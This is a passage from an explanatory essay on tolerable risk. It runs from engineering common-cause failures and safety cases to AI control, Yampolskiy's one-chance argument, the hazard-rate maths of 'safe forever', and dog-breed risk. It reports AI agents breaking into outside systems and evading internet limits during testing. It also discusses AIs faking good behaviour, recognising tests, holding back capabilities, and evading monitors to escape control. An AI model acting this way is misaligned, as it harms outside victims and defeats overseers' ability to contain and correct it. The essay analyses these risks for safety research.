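Now suppose that all three take their readings from one gauge, which sticks once in every 1,000 times. The tank overflows if the gauge sticks or if the three safeguards happen to fail separately, so the probability is about

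1/1,000 + 1/1,000,000

This is about 1,000 times worse than before. A fourth safeguard connected to the same gauge would reduce the second term to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 1,000. Replacing the gauge instead with one that sticks once in 100,000 times would bring the total down to about 1 in 90,000.

A common-cause failure of this kind brought down United Airlines Flight 232 in 1989. The aircraft, a DC-10, had three hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces. Any one of them could have kept it flying, but all three ran through the tail. When the fan disc of the tail engine broke apart, fragments cut the lines and all the fluid drained. The crew steered with the two remaining engines and crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa, where 112 of the 296 people on board died.

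Investigators traced the break to a flaw in the disc's titanium and a crack that inspectors had missed. The industry changed its inspections, and DC-10s received a valve to keep some fluid in one hydraulic system if the lines in the tail were cut. The accident made later flights safer only because investigators could recover the parts and people were willing to pay for the changes.

Under current rules, the FAA counts any group of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show they are independent. Manufacturers must look for causes that could affect several parts at once, such as a fire, a leak, a loss of electrical power or the same maintenance mistake made on each part. They must also consider whether one event could disable both a system and the safeguard against its failure.

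### Twenty-seven programs

Shared faults are harder to find in software. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that hardware that wears out tends to fail independently, but design mistakes may not. Every copy of a program contains the same mistakes from the start, while identical pumps wear out at different times. Engineers hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes, but the 27 programs Knight and Leveson tested failed together far more often than chance would explain.

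Students at two American universities wrote these 27 programs from the same specification for a simplified anti-missile system and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all the programs on the same million randomly generated inputs and compared their answers with those of an extensively tested reference program.

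Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would have been expected if they failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

The programmers had often made the same mistakes. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong answers when the angles were nearly equal because computers round numbers. Programmers at both universities made such mistakes, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

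In the published counts, a single program failed on average about 702 times in a million. If three programs chosen at random had voted, at least two would have been wrong about 37 times in a million, making failures about 19 times rarer. If the programs had failed independently, the figure would have been about 1 in a million, an improvement of more than 600 times. Assuming independence would therefore have greatly overstated the benefit of redundancy.

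Knight and Leveson stressed that their result applied to one problem and did not show that the method never works. Some of the method's supporters attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that critics had described their work inaccurately.

According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made programs so cheap to produce that people are again experimenting with writing many versions of a program from one specification. If the same model writes all of them, they may well share more mistakes than the students' programs did. Similarly, when one AI model monitors another that had similar training, both may overlook the same danger.

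### When people can live with failure

Engineering tolerates failure partly because people learn from it. Suppose a new machine starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident each time someone uses it. (The numbers are invented.) If nobody improves it, a million uses will bring about 1,000 accidents. If investigators study each accident and find a change that halves the remaining risk, the first accident comes after about 1,000 uses on average, the next after 2,000 more and the one after that after another 4,000. The first k accidents therefore take about

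1,000 × (2ᵏ − 1)

uses, and ten accidents take about a million. Learning has reduced the number of accidents from about 1,000 to about 10.

Tolerating some number of accidents is acceptable only if the loss from each one is bounded. A machine may be useful enough to justify ten broken arms, but if a single accident could destroy a city, a machine that will probably have only ten accidents is not safe enough.

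Failures also have to be visible. If investigators notice only one accident in ten, the risk halves only once for every ten accidents, and a million uses cause about 66 accidents instead of 10. If they notice none, the risk never falls and the total is 1,000.

People must then be able to recover by stopping the machine, repairing the damage and trying again with a better design. There must also be enough repetition for the lessons to be useful. If the maker brings out a completely different machine after every 1,000 uses, most of the benefit disappears because the old lessons no longer apply.

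These conditions apply to society as a whole, so they can be met even when the victims never recover. The passengers who died at Sioux City did not benefit from the improved inspections. That is one reason to set stricter limits for people who did not choose a risk, as HSE does for the public.

Some accepted technologies meet the conditions poorly. Dam engineers can't let dozens of dams collapse above cities to learn how to build them, so they rely more on large safety margins and on learning from small problems, such as leaks and cracks, before they become large ones. This works only if the worst failures give some warning, and if the small problems are similar enough to those failures for engineers to learn how to prevent them.

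### Safety cases

A safety case combines the limits, the design and the evidence into a structured argument that a system is tolerably safe for a given use in a given setting. Britain introduced safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

For the chemical tank, the main claim might be that it will overflow less than once in 10,000 years. The owner would support this with smaller claims, for example that an alarm sounds when the tank is 80 per cent full and that a valve closes at 90 per cent. Test records would support both, and a wiring diagram would support the claim that the alarm and the valve do not share a gauge. A critic can then challenge a particular step, such as the accuracy of the diagram.

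A safety case can also be a long document that nobody questions. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although the aircraft had a safety case that was supposed to identify such hazards. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people involved had done the work badly, largely because they assumed the aircraft's long service record meant it was safe anyway. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as "structured, defensible arguments", but an argument is hardly defensible if nobody has looked for flaws in it.

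*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to catastrophic risks from AI. Suppose a company wants to release an AI agent that writes software. It would first describe everything it plans to deploy, including the monitoring software and the staff who review alerts. It would then replace the vague claim that the system will not cause a catastrophe with specific claims, for example, that no copy of the model will leave the company's servers. It would also have to justify its assumptions about the setting, for instance that outsiders can't steal the model.

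Next, the company would divide the system into parts and estimate the chance of each causing one of the unacceptable outcomes by itself. Finally, it would consider what the parts might do together, since a million copies of a model may be able to do things that one copy can't.

The case succeeds if the estimated probability of a catastrophe during a stated period is below an agreed limit. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1 per cent as an example of a limit and thousands of deaths as an example of a catastrophe, though they recommend lower limits for worse outcomes. A limit of 0.1 per cent would be very lax by British industrial standards. For an accident that killed 5,000 people, the extended version of HSE's criterion would allow a probability of 1 in 500,000 per year, which is 500 times stricter if the period is one year. If ten companies each ran a separate 0.1 per cent risk every year for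 ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be almost 10 per cent.

They divide the arguments that a developer might use into four types.

| Argument | What the developer claims | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The AI could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | Testers may miss a dangerous use that someone else finds |
| Control | The AI could not cause one, given the restrictions around it | The AI or its users may find a way round the restrictions |
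| Trustworthiness | The AI could cause one but reliably behaves as intended | It may behave differently in rare or new situations, or be faking good behaviour |
| Deference | AI advisers, at least as credible as human experts, judge the AI to be safe | Someone must first show that the advisers are trustworthy |

To argue that an AI cannot help cause a catastrophe, a red team lists ways it might do so and designs simpler tasks it would have to be able to do first. The developer then trains the AI on those tasks. If it still fails, that is much stronger evidence of inability than failure without training, because an AI that only lacked practice or was holding back would probably have improved. The argument also requires the testers to be about as good at finding dangerous uses as the people who might misuse the AI, which is difficult to show. Other people may later combine the AI with tools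 the testers never thought of.

In an argument from control, the developer accepts that the AI might be dangerous without restrictions. For example, a company might admit that its model could help to develop a weapon if it had free use of the internet, but argue that a monitoring system would prevent this. The red team then looks for the best way for the model or a user to get past the monitor. An argument from trustworthiness has to cover situations that no tester tried, so all the doubts about testing apply to it, including the possibility that the AI recognises the tests.

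Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on inability arguments while their systems are weak, and to move to arguments further down the table as the systems become more powerful. They rated 16 arguments on whether developers could soon make them, how much confidence they could give, and whether they would work for very powerful systems. None received full marks on all three. The highest-rated included monitoring and reading the AI's written reasoning. A safety case makes it easier to see where the evidence is weak, but it can't replace missing evidence.

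They also recommend that regulators review a "risk case", in which someone argues that the system is dangerous, and that auditors withdraw approval if new evidence undermines the original case. Both measures seem worth the effort, given the failure of the Nimrod safety case.

### What AI developers have to show

Neither California nor the European Union requires developers to prove that a powerful AI model is safe. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models used only internally, where the concern is that a model might get round human oversight.

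The California law requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. HSE's criterion concerns accidents of a similar size, but the California law sets no maximum probability. Companies that sign the EU code commit to deciding what level of risk is acceptable and going ahead only if their model stays within it.

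In both places, the developer has much more say over the acceptable level of risk than an aircraft manufacturer does. That is understandable while nobody agrees on how to measure the risk, but it means two companies could reach different decisions about the same model while each following its own rules.

Companies have made promises that go further than the law. An early version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three developers' policies and found that they all set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes Anthropic's 2025 policy, which committed the company to writing an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals to acceptable levels. But a company can rewrite its own policy. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions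 to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic had weakened its pledge to pause, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to make a safety case before a frontier training run could continue. A case made only at release may come too late, because a model can do harm before then if it escapes from the company's computers or if staff give it important work. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. This is hard because the finished model doesn't exist yet. The developer has to argue from earlier versions and from forecasts of what further training will do, and will probably need to update the case at agreed points during the run.

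### Who has to prove what

A safety case also places the burden of proof on the developer, which matters most when the evidence is poor. Suppose the evidence shows only that the yearly risk from a new system is between 1 in a million and 1 in 50, and the acceptable limit is 1 in 10,000. The developer cannot show that the risk is below the limit, so the system stays switched off. If a regulator instead had to show that the risk was above the limit, the developer could go ahead on the same evidence.

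Older industries mostly place the burden of proving safety on whoever creates the risk. An American aircraft manufacturer has to satisfy the FAA before it can sell an airliner, and under the 1949 coal case, the owner had to show that a missing precaution would have cost far too much. AI developers now have to explain more, but in California they can still release a model without first convincing a regulator that it is safe.

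The strongest objection to putting the whole burden on developers is that useful systems will go unused because nobody can produce the evidence. Delaying a good medical system may lead to deaths, and a large company can afford to write a long safety case more easily than a small one. This is a good reason to require less evidence for systems that can do only limited harm. It is a much weaker reason when a system's failure could kill thousands of people, because wrongly allowing that system could do far more harm than waiting.

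The Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, puts the burden firmly on developers. Its signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably.

This standard differs from a proof because scientists could agree based on several imperfect kinds of evidence, as they do about medicines. They could also agree and be wrong, or fail to agree about a system that was in fact safe. The statement doesn't specify whose agreement would count or how much risk "safely" would allow, so a regulator would have to settle both before applying it. The demand for public support has a clearer precedent, since HSE also considers public concern and sometimes gives it more weight than the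 calculated risk.

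## Whether powerful AI allows a second chance

Engineers can tolerate failure when the damage is limited and people can learn from it. A failure is irrecoverable if nobody can repair the damage, learn from it and try again. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that a superintelligent AI could fail in this way, and that people would therefore have to make it safe at the first attempt and keep it safe for ever.

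### The one-chance argument

Yampolskiy has made the argument in several places, and its steps are roughly these:

1. If people lose control of a superintelligent system, everyone could die, and nobody could then try again.
2. Such a system would act very often, for a very long time.
3. Every action carries some chance of a fatal failure, and no method can reduce that chance to zero.
4. A system that is merely very reliable will therefore almost certainly fail in the end.

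Yampolskiy compares AI with computer security. In *Dangers of Superintelligent AI*, a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he points out that a hacking victim can get a new password and a new credit card, but nobody can get a new humanity. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016; the second name appears to be a joke about Microsoft's software) had already made the comparison. It argues that security specialists try to reduce the number of successful attacks, whereas AI safety has to ensure that none succeed. Security failures are also usually partial, such as the theft of some records, while the paper treats control of a superintelligence as all or nothing.

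The third step draws on a list of AI failures since 1959, from which they generalise that an AI designed to do something will eventually fail to do it. Yampolskiy also argues that verification can raise confidence in a system to 99.9 per cent and beyond, but never to 100. He is right that no proof removes all doubt about a physical machine, though the theorems on undecidability add little support for this.

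In *Roman Yampolskiy on Objections to AI Safety*, an episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast, the interviewer objects that nobody expects bridges or cars to be 100 per cent safe. Yampolskiy replies that he accepts some risk whenever he crosses a road, but that if all 8 billion people would die with him, they would lock him up and never let him cross one.

The reply explains why the acceptable risk to everyone should be far lower than the acceptable risk to one pedestrian, but it doesn't show that it should be zero. Yampolskiy partly concedes this later in the conversation. He calls a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction "insanely high", but says that a single risk of one in a trillion trillion trillion might be acceptable if it brought enormous benefits for everyone. He also says that if an asteroid were going to kill everyone in ten years and nothing else could stop it, switching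 on a superintelligence after nine and a half years might make sense. His standard is therefore an extremely strict form of tolerable safety, which depends on the alternatives. He thinks the alternatives are good, because narrow systems, like the one that predicts protein shapes, could provide most of the benefits.

### A billion decisions a second

To show why 99.9 per cent is not enough, Yampolskiy imagines a system that makes a billion decisions a second for 100 years, or about 3 × 10¹⁸ decisions in total. He doesn't give the error rate this system would need, but it can be calculated. If each decision has a chance p of being a fatal error, and errors are independent, the chance of making n decisions without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, as with the climbs on the ladder. For a 99 per cent chance of no fatal errors, p has to be about 0.01/n, or 3 × 10⁻²¹. An error rate of one in a billion, which would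 be excellent for most software, would produce a fatal error about once a second. By the rule of three, confirming the required rate would take about 30,000 years of flawless running at the same speed.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that each one is fatal, and both assumptions are doubtful.

The decisions are unlikely to be independent, because many will be similar and a program that handles an input correctly will usually do so again. Suppose engineers are 99 per cent sure that a system has no flaw that could ever cause a fatal error. If they are right, it will make no such error whether it makes ten decisions or 3 × 10¹⁸, so the chance of a safe century is at least 99 per cent.

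The number of changes to the system then matters more than the number of decisions. If developers retrain the system every year, and each new version has a 1 per cent chance of containing a fatal flaw, the chance that 100 versions are all free of one is 37 per cent. Nobody has good grounds for 99 per cent confidence that even one version of a large language model is free of fatal flaws. All copies of a version also share the same flaws, so a failure could be hard to contain.

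The other assumption, that every error is fatal, is false of ordinary mistakes. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported a nuclear attack, a failure included in Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's list. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, and no war followed. If only one error in a trillion gets past every safeguard and ends in catastrophe, the acceptable error rate rises from 3 × 10⁻²¹ to about 3 in a billion, which is still demanding but no longer absurd.

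These corrections work best for accidents. A system that wanted to escape human control would look for the one action that got past the safeguards, and Yampolskiy says it could dig under a fence or climb over it. The number of decisions would then hardly matter, since one successful deception might be enough. The risk would depend mainly on whether the system had such aims and could pursue them, and we can infer very little about either from the rate of a billion decisions a second.

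### Safe for ever

Yampolskiy says people need to be "a hundred percent indefinitely" safe. Whether that follows depends on the hazard rate, the probability of failure in the next unit of time given no failure so far.

If the hazard rate stays at 1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving n years is 0.99ⁿ. This is 90 per cent after ten years, 37 per cent after 100 and about 0.004 per cent after 1,000. The half-life, the time after which failure is as likely as not, is about 69 years. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same model to AI agents and calculates that an agent can work with success rate p for ln(p)/ln(q) times as long as it can with success rate q. If an agent completes one-hour tasks half the time, it should complete 99 per cent of tasks only if they last about 52 seconds. By the same formula, for humanity to have a 99 per cent chance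 of surviving a century at a constant hazard rate, the half-life would have to be about 6,900 years, which is a yearly risk of about 1 in 10,000.

Any constant risk makes failure certain in the end, but a falling one may not. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, worked out what it would take for something, such as a computer file or a civilisation, to have a chance of surviving for ever. Suppose the chance of surviving the first year is p, the second pᵇ, the third p to the power b², and so on, with b between 0 and 1. When the risk is small, this means that it is multiplied by b each year. The chance of surviving every year is the product of all these terms, and because 1 + b + b² + … adds up to 1/(1 − b), that product is

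p^(1/(1 − b))

Eubanks calls 1/(1 − b) the "years at risk", because an endless future with a falling risk is as dangerous as that many years at the original risk. If a risk of 1 per cent halves every year, then b is 0.5, the years at risk are 2, and the total risk for all time is about 2 per cent.

| What happens to a yearly risk of 1 per cent | Years at risk | Total risk for all time |
|---|---|---|
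| It never changes | No limit | 100 per cent |
| It falls by a hundredth each year | 100 | 63 per cent |
| It falls by a tenth each year | 10 | 9.6 per cent |
| It falls by a fifth each year | 5 | 4.9 per cent |
| It halves each year | 2 | 2 per cent |

Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb, applied the fourth of these calculations to nuclear war and got a probability of 5 per cent. In the Oman Observer article *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022), a Harvard professor quotes him and comments that people can live moral lives with that probability.

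Failure is certain eventually unless the yearly risk falls fast enough. A risk of 1 per cent in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on would shrink towards zero too slowly to prevent this, although the chance of failure would not reach 50 per cent for nearly 10³⁰ years. A small risk that never goes away also makes failure certain eventually, as Eubanks shows. If a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year remained after all the others had disappeared, it would lead to a chance of failure of about 1 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over 10,000 years.

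It is therefore possible to stay safe "indefinitely" without being perfect in any one year, provided the risk keeps falling. But the starting level matters a great deal. If the first year's risk is 30 per cent, halving it every year still leaves a total risk of about one half, most of it at the beginning, before anyone has had time to learn much.

### What could lower the hazard rate, and what could raise it

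Research is the most obvious way to lower the risk from the arrival of superintelligence. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that this risk will probably fall as researchers learn more about alignment, and perhaps as AI models become better at understanding instructions. It starts from a personal estimate of 50 per cent and suggests counting the problem as solved at a level such as 1 in 1,000. Reaching that level would take about nine halvings, so if each took two years, people would have to wait 18 years before building the system. Because the risk comes from a single transition, the benefit of research depends on people delaying that transition in the meantime.

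In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, notes that aviation took 50 years to cut deaths per passenger kilometre by a factor of about 100, or nearly 9 per cent a year. If a yearly risk started at 1 per cent and fell at that rate, the total risk over all time would be about 11 per cent. Barak adds that AI developers don't have 50 years, and that they can't judge success by a single outcome such as a safe landing.

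Spare copies can also lower the risk. Eubanks imagines someone who keeps data on a hard drive with a 50 per cent chance of failing each year, adds one more drive every year and replaces any that fail. If the drives fail independently, the data has a 29 per cent chance of lasting for ever. Humanity has no spare copy on another planet, so it has to rely on what Eubanks describes as the other strategy, to keep getting better at predicting dangers.

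The hazard rate could also rise. New models can do things that old ones couldn't, and people give them access to more money, machinery and computer systems. Yampolskiy suggests that a system that could escape control might wait for years while it collected resources and made backups of itself. He also expects people to stop checking a system once it has been right often enough. Each of these changes could increase the danger without causing a visible failure.

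Progress on safety may then look impressive on its own and still fail to keep up with the risk from more powerful systems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers halve the yearly risk of catastrophe every year while more powerful systems triple it. The risk rises by half each year, from 1 per cent to 1.5 per cent and then 2.25 per cent, and the chance that a catastrophe has already happened passes 50 per cent in the ninth year.

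### Whether small failures come first

Lex Fridman, who interviewed Yampolskiy, expects AI's abilities to grow in small enough steps for people to see what kind of harm is coming and prepare for it. He says that getting a model to do something its developer didn't intend is a long way from getting it to kill billions of people. He thinks a dramatic but limited accident would alert everyone, and regulators and engineers could then respond to a danger they understood. He also expects people to take a decade or two to trust AI with power grids and governments. Fridman says he is partly playing devil's advocate, but many people hold this view.

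Yampolskiy agrees that damage has so far been proportionate to what systems can do. When a program that plays noughts and crosses fails, it loses a game, and when a spellchecker fails, it misspells a word. But he argues that developers find out what a model can do only after they have trained it, and that they may train past the point at which it becomes dangerous. They can also test only for abilities they think of. When Fridman asks whether hidden abilities could be vastly greater than the visible ones, Yampolskiy gives the example of a savant who can multiply 20-digit numbers but never mentions it unless someone asks. The example shows that abilities can go unnoticed, but not that a hidden ability could be great enough to destroy civilisation.

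He also doubts that people would respond to a warning. He says accidents work like vaccines, because each survivable one makes the next seem less alarming. If an AI accident kills 12 people, others will point out that smoking kills far more and that everyone else is still here, and development will continue.

Events in 2026 partly support both men's views. OpenAI and Anthropic said that AI agents they were testing had broken into outside organisations' computer systems. Both companies then paused some of their training or testing. In September another OpenAI agent got round limits on its internet access during training, and the company announced a wider pause. According to press reports, OpenAI also shelved the release of a new model.

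Fridman's view predicts much of this. The developers got a second chance in the sense that the failures were serious but limited, people found out about them, companies gave up time and money in response, and researchers could study what the agents had done. The companies' response counts against the claim that accidents never slow anyone down.

But the agents escaped tests that should have contained them, and their developers were slow to notice. OpenAI traced one attack to its own agents only after the victim made it public, and some of the breaches that Anthropic disclosed at the end of July dated back to April. The September incident came after OpenAI had paused once and tightened its controls. The companies also chose when to stop and when to start again. Most importantly, people could recover because these agents' abilities were limited, and Yampolskiy's argument is about systems that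 can do much more. The incidents are good evidence that small failures can come before large ones, but weaker evidence that people learn from the small ones quickly enough.

### Alarms and rival systems

Barak accepts that some AI systems will be dangerous and asks how people could survive them. Part of his answer is to rely more on detection than on prevention. He quotes Butler Lampson, a former colleague at Microsoft, who used to say that alarms, not locks, protect houses from burglary.

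If a model refuses forbidden requests 99 per cent of the time, an attacker who needs one forbidden answer has a 63 per cent chance of getting it within 100 independent attempts. A monitoring system that flags each suspicious request with a probability of only 5 per cent has a 0.6 per cent chance of missing all 100. The difference arises because the attacker needs to get past the refusals only once but has to escape detection on every attempt. Investigators can also look into a flagged request without disturbing the many users who ask similar questions for good reasons.

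The attempts may not be independent, since an attacker who finds a way to avoid the monitor can keep using it. Detection must also come before the harm. A burglar alarm works because the police can arrive while the burglar is still in the house, or catch him later, but neither helps if the first successful attack is fatal. In 2026, detection took days in one case and months in others. Barak would probably see these delays as a reason to spend more on monitoring, which he suggests may need more computing power than the model it watches. He also warns that monitoring on this scale could help governments spy on their citizens.

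Barak also disputes that one failure would be the last. He argues that the damage a hostile agent can do depends on how powerful it is compared with everyone else. North Korea, with more than 50 nuclear bombs, could have dominated the world of 200 years ago, but today it is a poor and isolated state because others are far stronger. Similarly, a hostile superintelligence could do only limited damage if people had many other superintelligent systems working on defence. Those systems would probably discover dangerous technologies first and give people time to prepare. Barak concedes that if only one superintelligence existed and it wanted to destroy humanity, "we'd be doomed".

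He also doubts that there will be a first attempt in Yampolskiy's sense. AI abilities improve unevenly, and companies in many countries use them as they appear, so people may recognise human-level AI only after it has arrived, as they do with recessions.

This is a strong objection to treating every failure of control as the end of the world, but it depends on the defenders' systems being reliable and not failing for the same reason as the attacker's. If most of these systems come from a few companies that use similar training methods, a flaw that makes one hostile could make many hostile, which engineers would call a common-cause failure, and the hostile systems might cooperate. The balance also depends on how much easier it is to attack than to defend. A new virus might spread long before anyone could make a vaccine, even if the defenders had excellent AI. Barak argues that very large attacks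 are disproportionately hard, because killing 1,000 people at once is harder than killing the same number in many small attacks. One of his readers replied that the number of people a single evil person can kill has been rising throughout history, and that superintelligence could raise it very quickly. Nobody knows which of these two effects would be stronger.

### Failure as the expected outcome

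Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach a conclusion much like Yampolskiy's without asking for perfection. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they write that a proof of safety is probably impossible even in principle, and probably wouldn't be worth pursuing anyway. They think society should take justified risks. But they claim that people should expect superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone.

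They compare AI to a car that is heading for a cliff, so the driver has to stop. If the car only had faulty seatbelts and airbags, a cautious passenger might suggest pulling over. They argue that developers grow an AI through training without choosing its aims, so a superintelligence would end up with drives that had little to do with what its developers intended.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, calculations about tiny error rates hardly matter. One person may tolerate a 1 in 10 risk of catastrophe and another only 1 in a million, but both should refuse a risk of 90 per cent. The disagreement is then a factual one about how likely present methods are to fail, which makes their position easier to test than Yampolskiy's. Strong evidence that the risk was only 1 per cent would refute Yudkowsky and Soares, but Yampolskiy would still call that risk far too high.

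Fridman says that the engineers who build leading systems usually put the chance of AI killing all humans at 1 to 20 per cent. These are personal judgements, with no record of past superintelligences to check them against. But anyone who accepts even the lowest figure has a good reason to delay, whether or not they expect doom or demand perfect safety. British regulators would never accept a risk of that size for a chemical works whose failure could kill a whole city.

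The strongest case for going ahead therefore has to show that the risk is very low, that it will soon fall, or that waiting is also very dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares have said they are not asking for the impossible, so accusing critics of doing so does not answer them.

### The doomed climber

Most people on both sides think safety work helps, even if it cannot provide a guarantee. *AI Safety* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2024) argues that under certain assumptions safety work makes things worse. The paper presents this as a puzzle, a reasonable-looking argument for a conclusion most people will find very hard to believe.

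They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't stop her from falling, but it will help her climb higher first. A fall from four feet might break a bone, while a fall from a hundred would kill her, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk.

The argument about AI has four premises. First, a safety failure, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, will happen at some point. Second, the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse people should expect things to be. Third, safety work means that the first failure comes when AI is more powerful. Fourth, people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

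Suppose an AI failure would do 1 unit of harm today, and that this harm doubles every year as AI becomes more powerful. If safety work delays the failure from year three to year six, the harm rises from 8 units to 64, eight times as much.

An optimist could reasonably deny that failure is certain if the yearly risk keeps falling. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety must then improve faster than the danger grows. If the yearly risk halves while the potential harm doubles, each year adds about the same expected harm, and the total keeps growing. They doubt that safety can do better than this, because it depends on fallible people and because perfection becomes harder and harder to approach. They suggest that a dart player finds it more than ten times as hard to hit a target a tenth of the size, whereas causing harm takes no such precision. Even if AI also helps with defence, a brief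 period in which attack is ahead could be enough for a disaster.

This answer is strongest if the harm has no upper limit. Once a failure would kill everyone, a more powerful AI can't kill more people, so any further reduction in the risk of failure lowers the expected harm. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that their argument may stop applying once a failure is fatal, but suggest that an AI might do something worse, such as torture people for ever.

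Another reply is to reduce the harm a failure does, for example by limiting what a failed system can reach. They accept that some such measures are useful, and compare them to handles fixed to the rock, which help a climber go higher but also let her catch hold if she falls. They add that a measure can do harm by making the timing of failure less predictable. If harm starts at one unit and doubles every year, a failure after exactly five years does 32 units of harm, while an even chance of failure after three or seven years does 68 on average, although the average time to failure is the same.

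Another objection is that the first failure is the wrong thing to measure. Cappelen and colleagues describe a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Someone who can save only the village should obviously do so, even though the first disaster will then be the larger one in the town. They reply that later AI disasters, unlike the terrorist's later attacks, are not certain, and that an early disaster might prompt people to prevent a later one.

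That reply reveals a weakness in their own argument. Letting the climber fall from four feet helps only if the fall keeps her off the higher parts of the rock. If she buys chalk from somebody else and climbs again, the early fall has only injured her. An early AI disaster likewise helps only if it makes people stop or become more careful, yet Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people will learn from failures fast enough. If Yampolskiy is right that accidents work like vaccines, an early disaster might make a later one more likely. The pauses of 2026 suggest that failures do slow developers down, but those failures killed nobody, so they give no reason to allow one that kills 10,000 people.

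The argument also applies only to safety work that helps people build more powerful systems. A fix that makes an unreliable agent reliable enough to sell may be like the climber's chalk, since the sales help pay for a more powerful agent. A limit on how powerful systems may become is more like persuading the climber to come down. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on some kinds of AI research as one policy that might follow from their argument. The argument is a poor reason to abandon safety work, but it does justify asking whether each measure will reduce the danger or mainly encourage people to build more powerful systems.

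## What it takes to call a dog breed safe

People have argued for decades about whether some dog breeds are safe, and dogs bite often enough to give researchers plenty of cases to study. The argument is hard to settle partly because "this breed is safe" can mean four things.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| No dog of the breed will ever attack anyone | A single attack |
| Attacks by the breed are rare | Many attacks per dog |
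| Attacks are rarer than in other breeds | A lower rate in another breed kept in similar conditions |
| Attacks by the breed do little damage | Severe injuries or deaths among the victims |

Calling a dog breed safe can be a claim of absolute safety, or it can mean only that the breed is safer than others. Comparing breeds involves both how often they bite and how much harm they do, since a small terrier breed might bite often without hurting anyone much, while a large guard breed might bite very rarely but kill.

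Whether dog attacks are rare depends on what counts as an attack. A survey included in the research review *Dog bites and canine-related injuries* (The Journalist's Resource, 2013) estimated that dogs bit about 4.5 million Americans a year in 2001–2003, and that 885,000 of them needed medical attention. In *Co-occurrence of potentially preventable factors in 256 dog bite–related fatalities* (2013), Patronek, Sacks and colleagues counted about 26 deaths a year in the United States between 2000 and 2009, among some 69 million dogs. That is roughly one bite a year for every 15 dogs, one bite needing medical attention for every 78, and one death for every 2.7 million.

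The claim that a breed could never attack is false for many breeds. An earlier study in the same review found at least 25 breeds among the dogs that killed people in the United States over 20 years. The British veterinary charity PDSA, in *Our position on the XL Bully ban*, argues that breed laws are ineffective "because any dog can be aggressive". This is a good reply to someone who thinks a certain breed could never attack. But supporters of breed laws need only claim that some breeds attack more often than others or do more damage, which could be true even if any dog can be aggressive.

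### Ten attacks by one breed and one by another

As an invented example, suppose breed A has a million dogs and 10 severe attacks a year, and breed B has 10,000 dogs and one severe attack a year. Attacks by A would appear in the news ten times as often. But A's rate is 1 attack per 100,000 dogs and B's is 1 per 10,000, so B is ten times as dangerous per dog. If a government banned A because it had more attacks, and all A's owners switched to B, severe attacks would rise from 11 a year to about 101.

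Even so, 99.99 per cent of B's dogs harm nobody in a given year. An owner can be almost certain that their dog won't severely injure anyone this year, while an insurer who covers all 10,000 should expect to pay for an attack. Both are right, because the owner is judging one dog and the insurer is judging the whole breed, but they would probably disagree about banning B.

The figure for B is also much less certain than the figure for A. If a witness mistakes one of A's ten attackers for a B, B's count doubles and B appears to be 22 times as dangerous as A. Even if B's dogs were no more dangerous than A's, they would average 0.1 attacks a year, so about one year in ten would have at least one attack. A single attack is therefore weak evidence against a rare breed. Ten attacks in ten years would be very strong evidence, because chance alone would produce that many only about once in 9 million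 decades.

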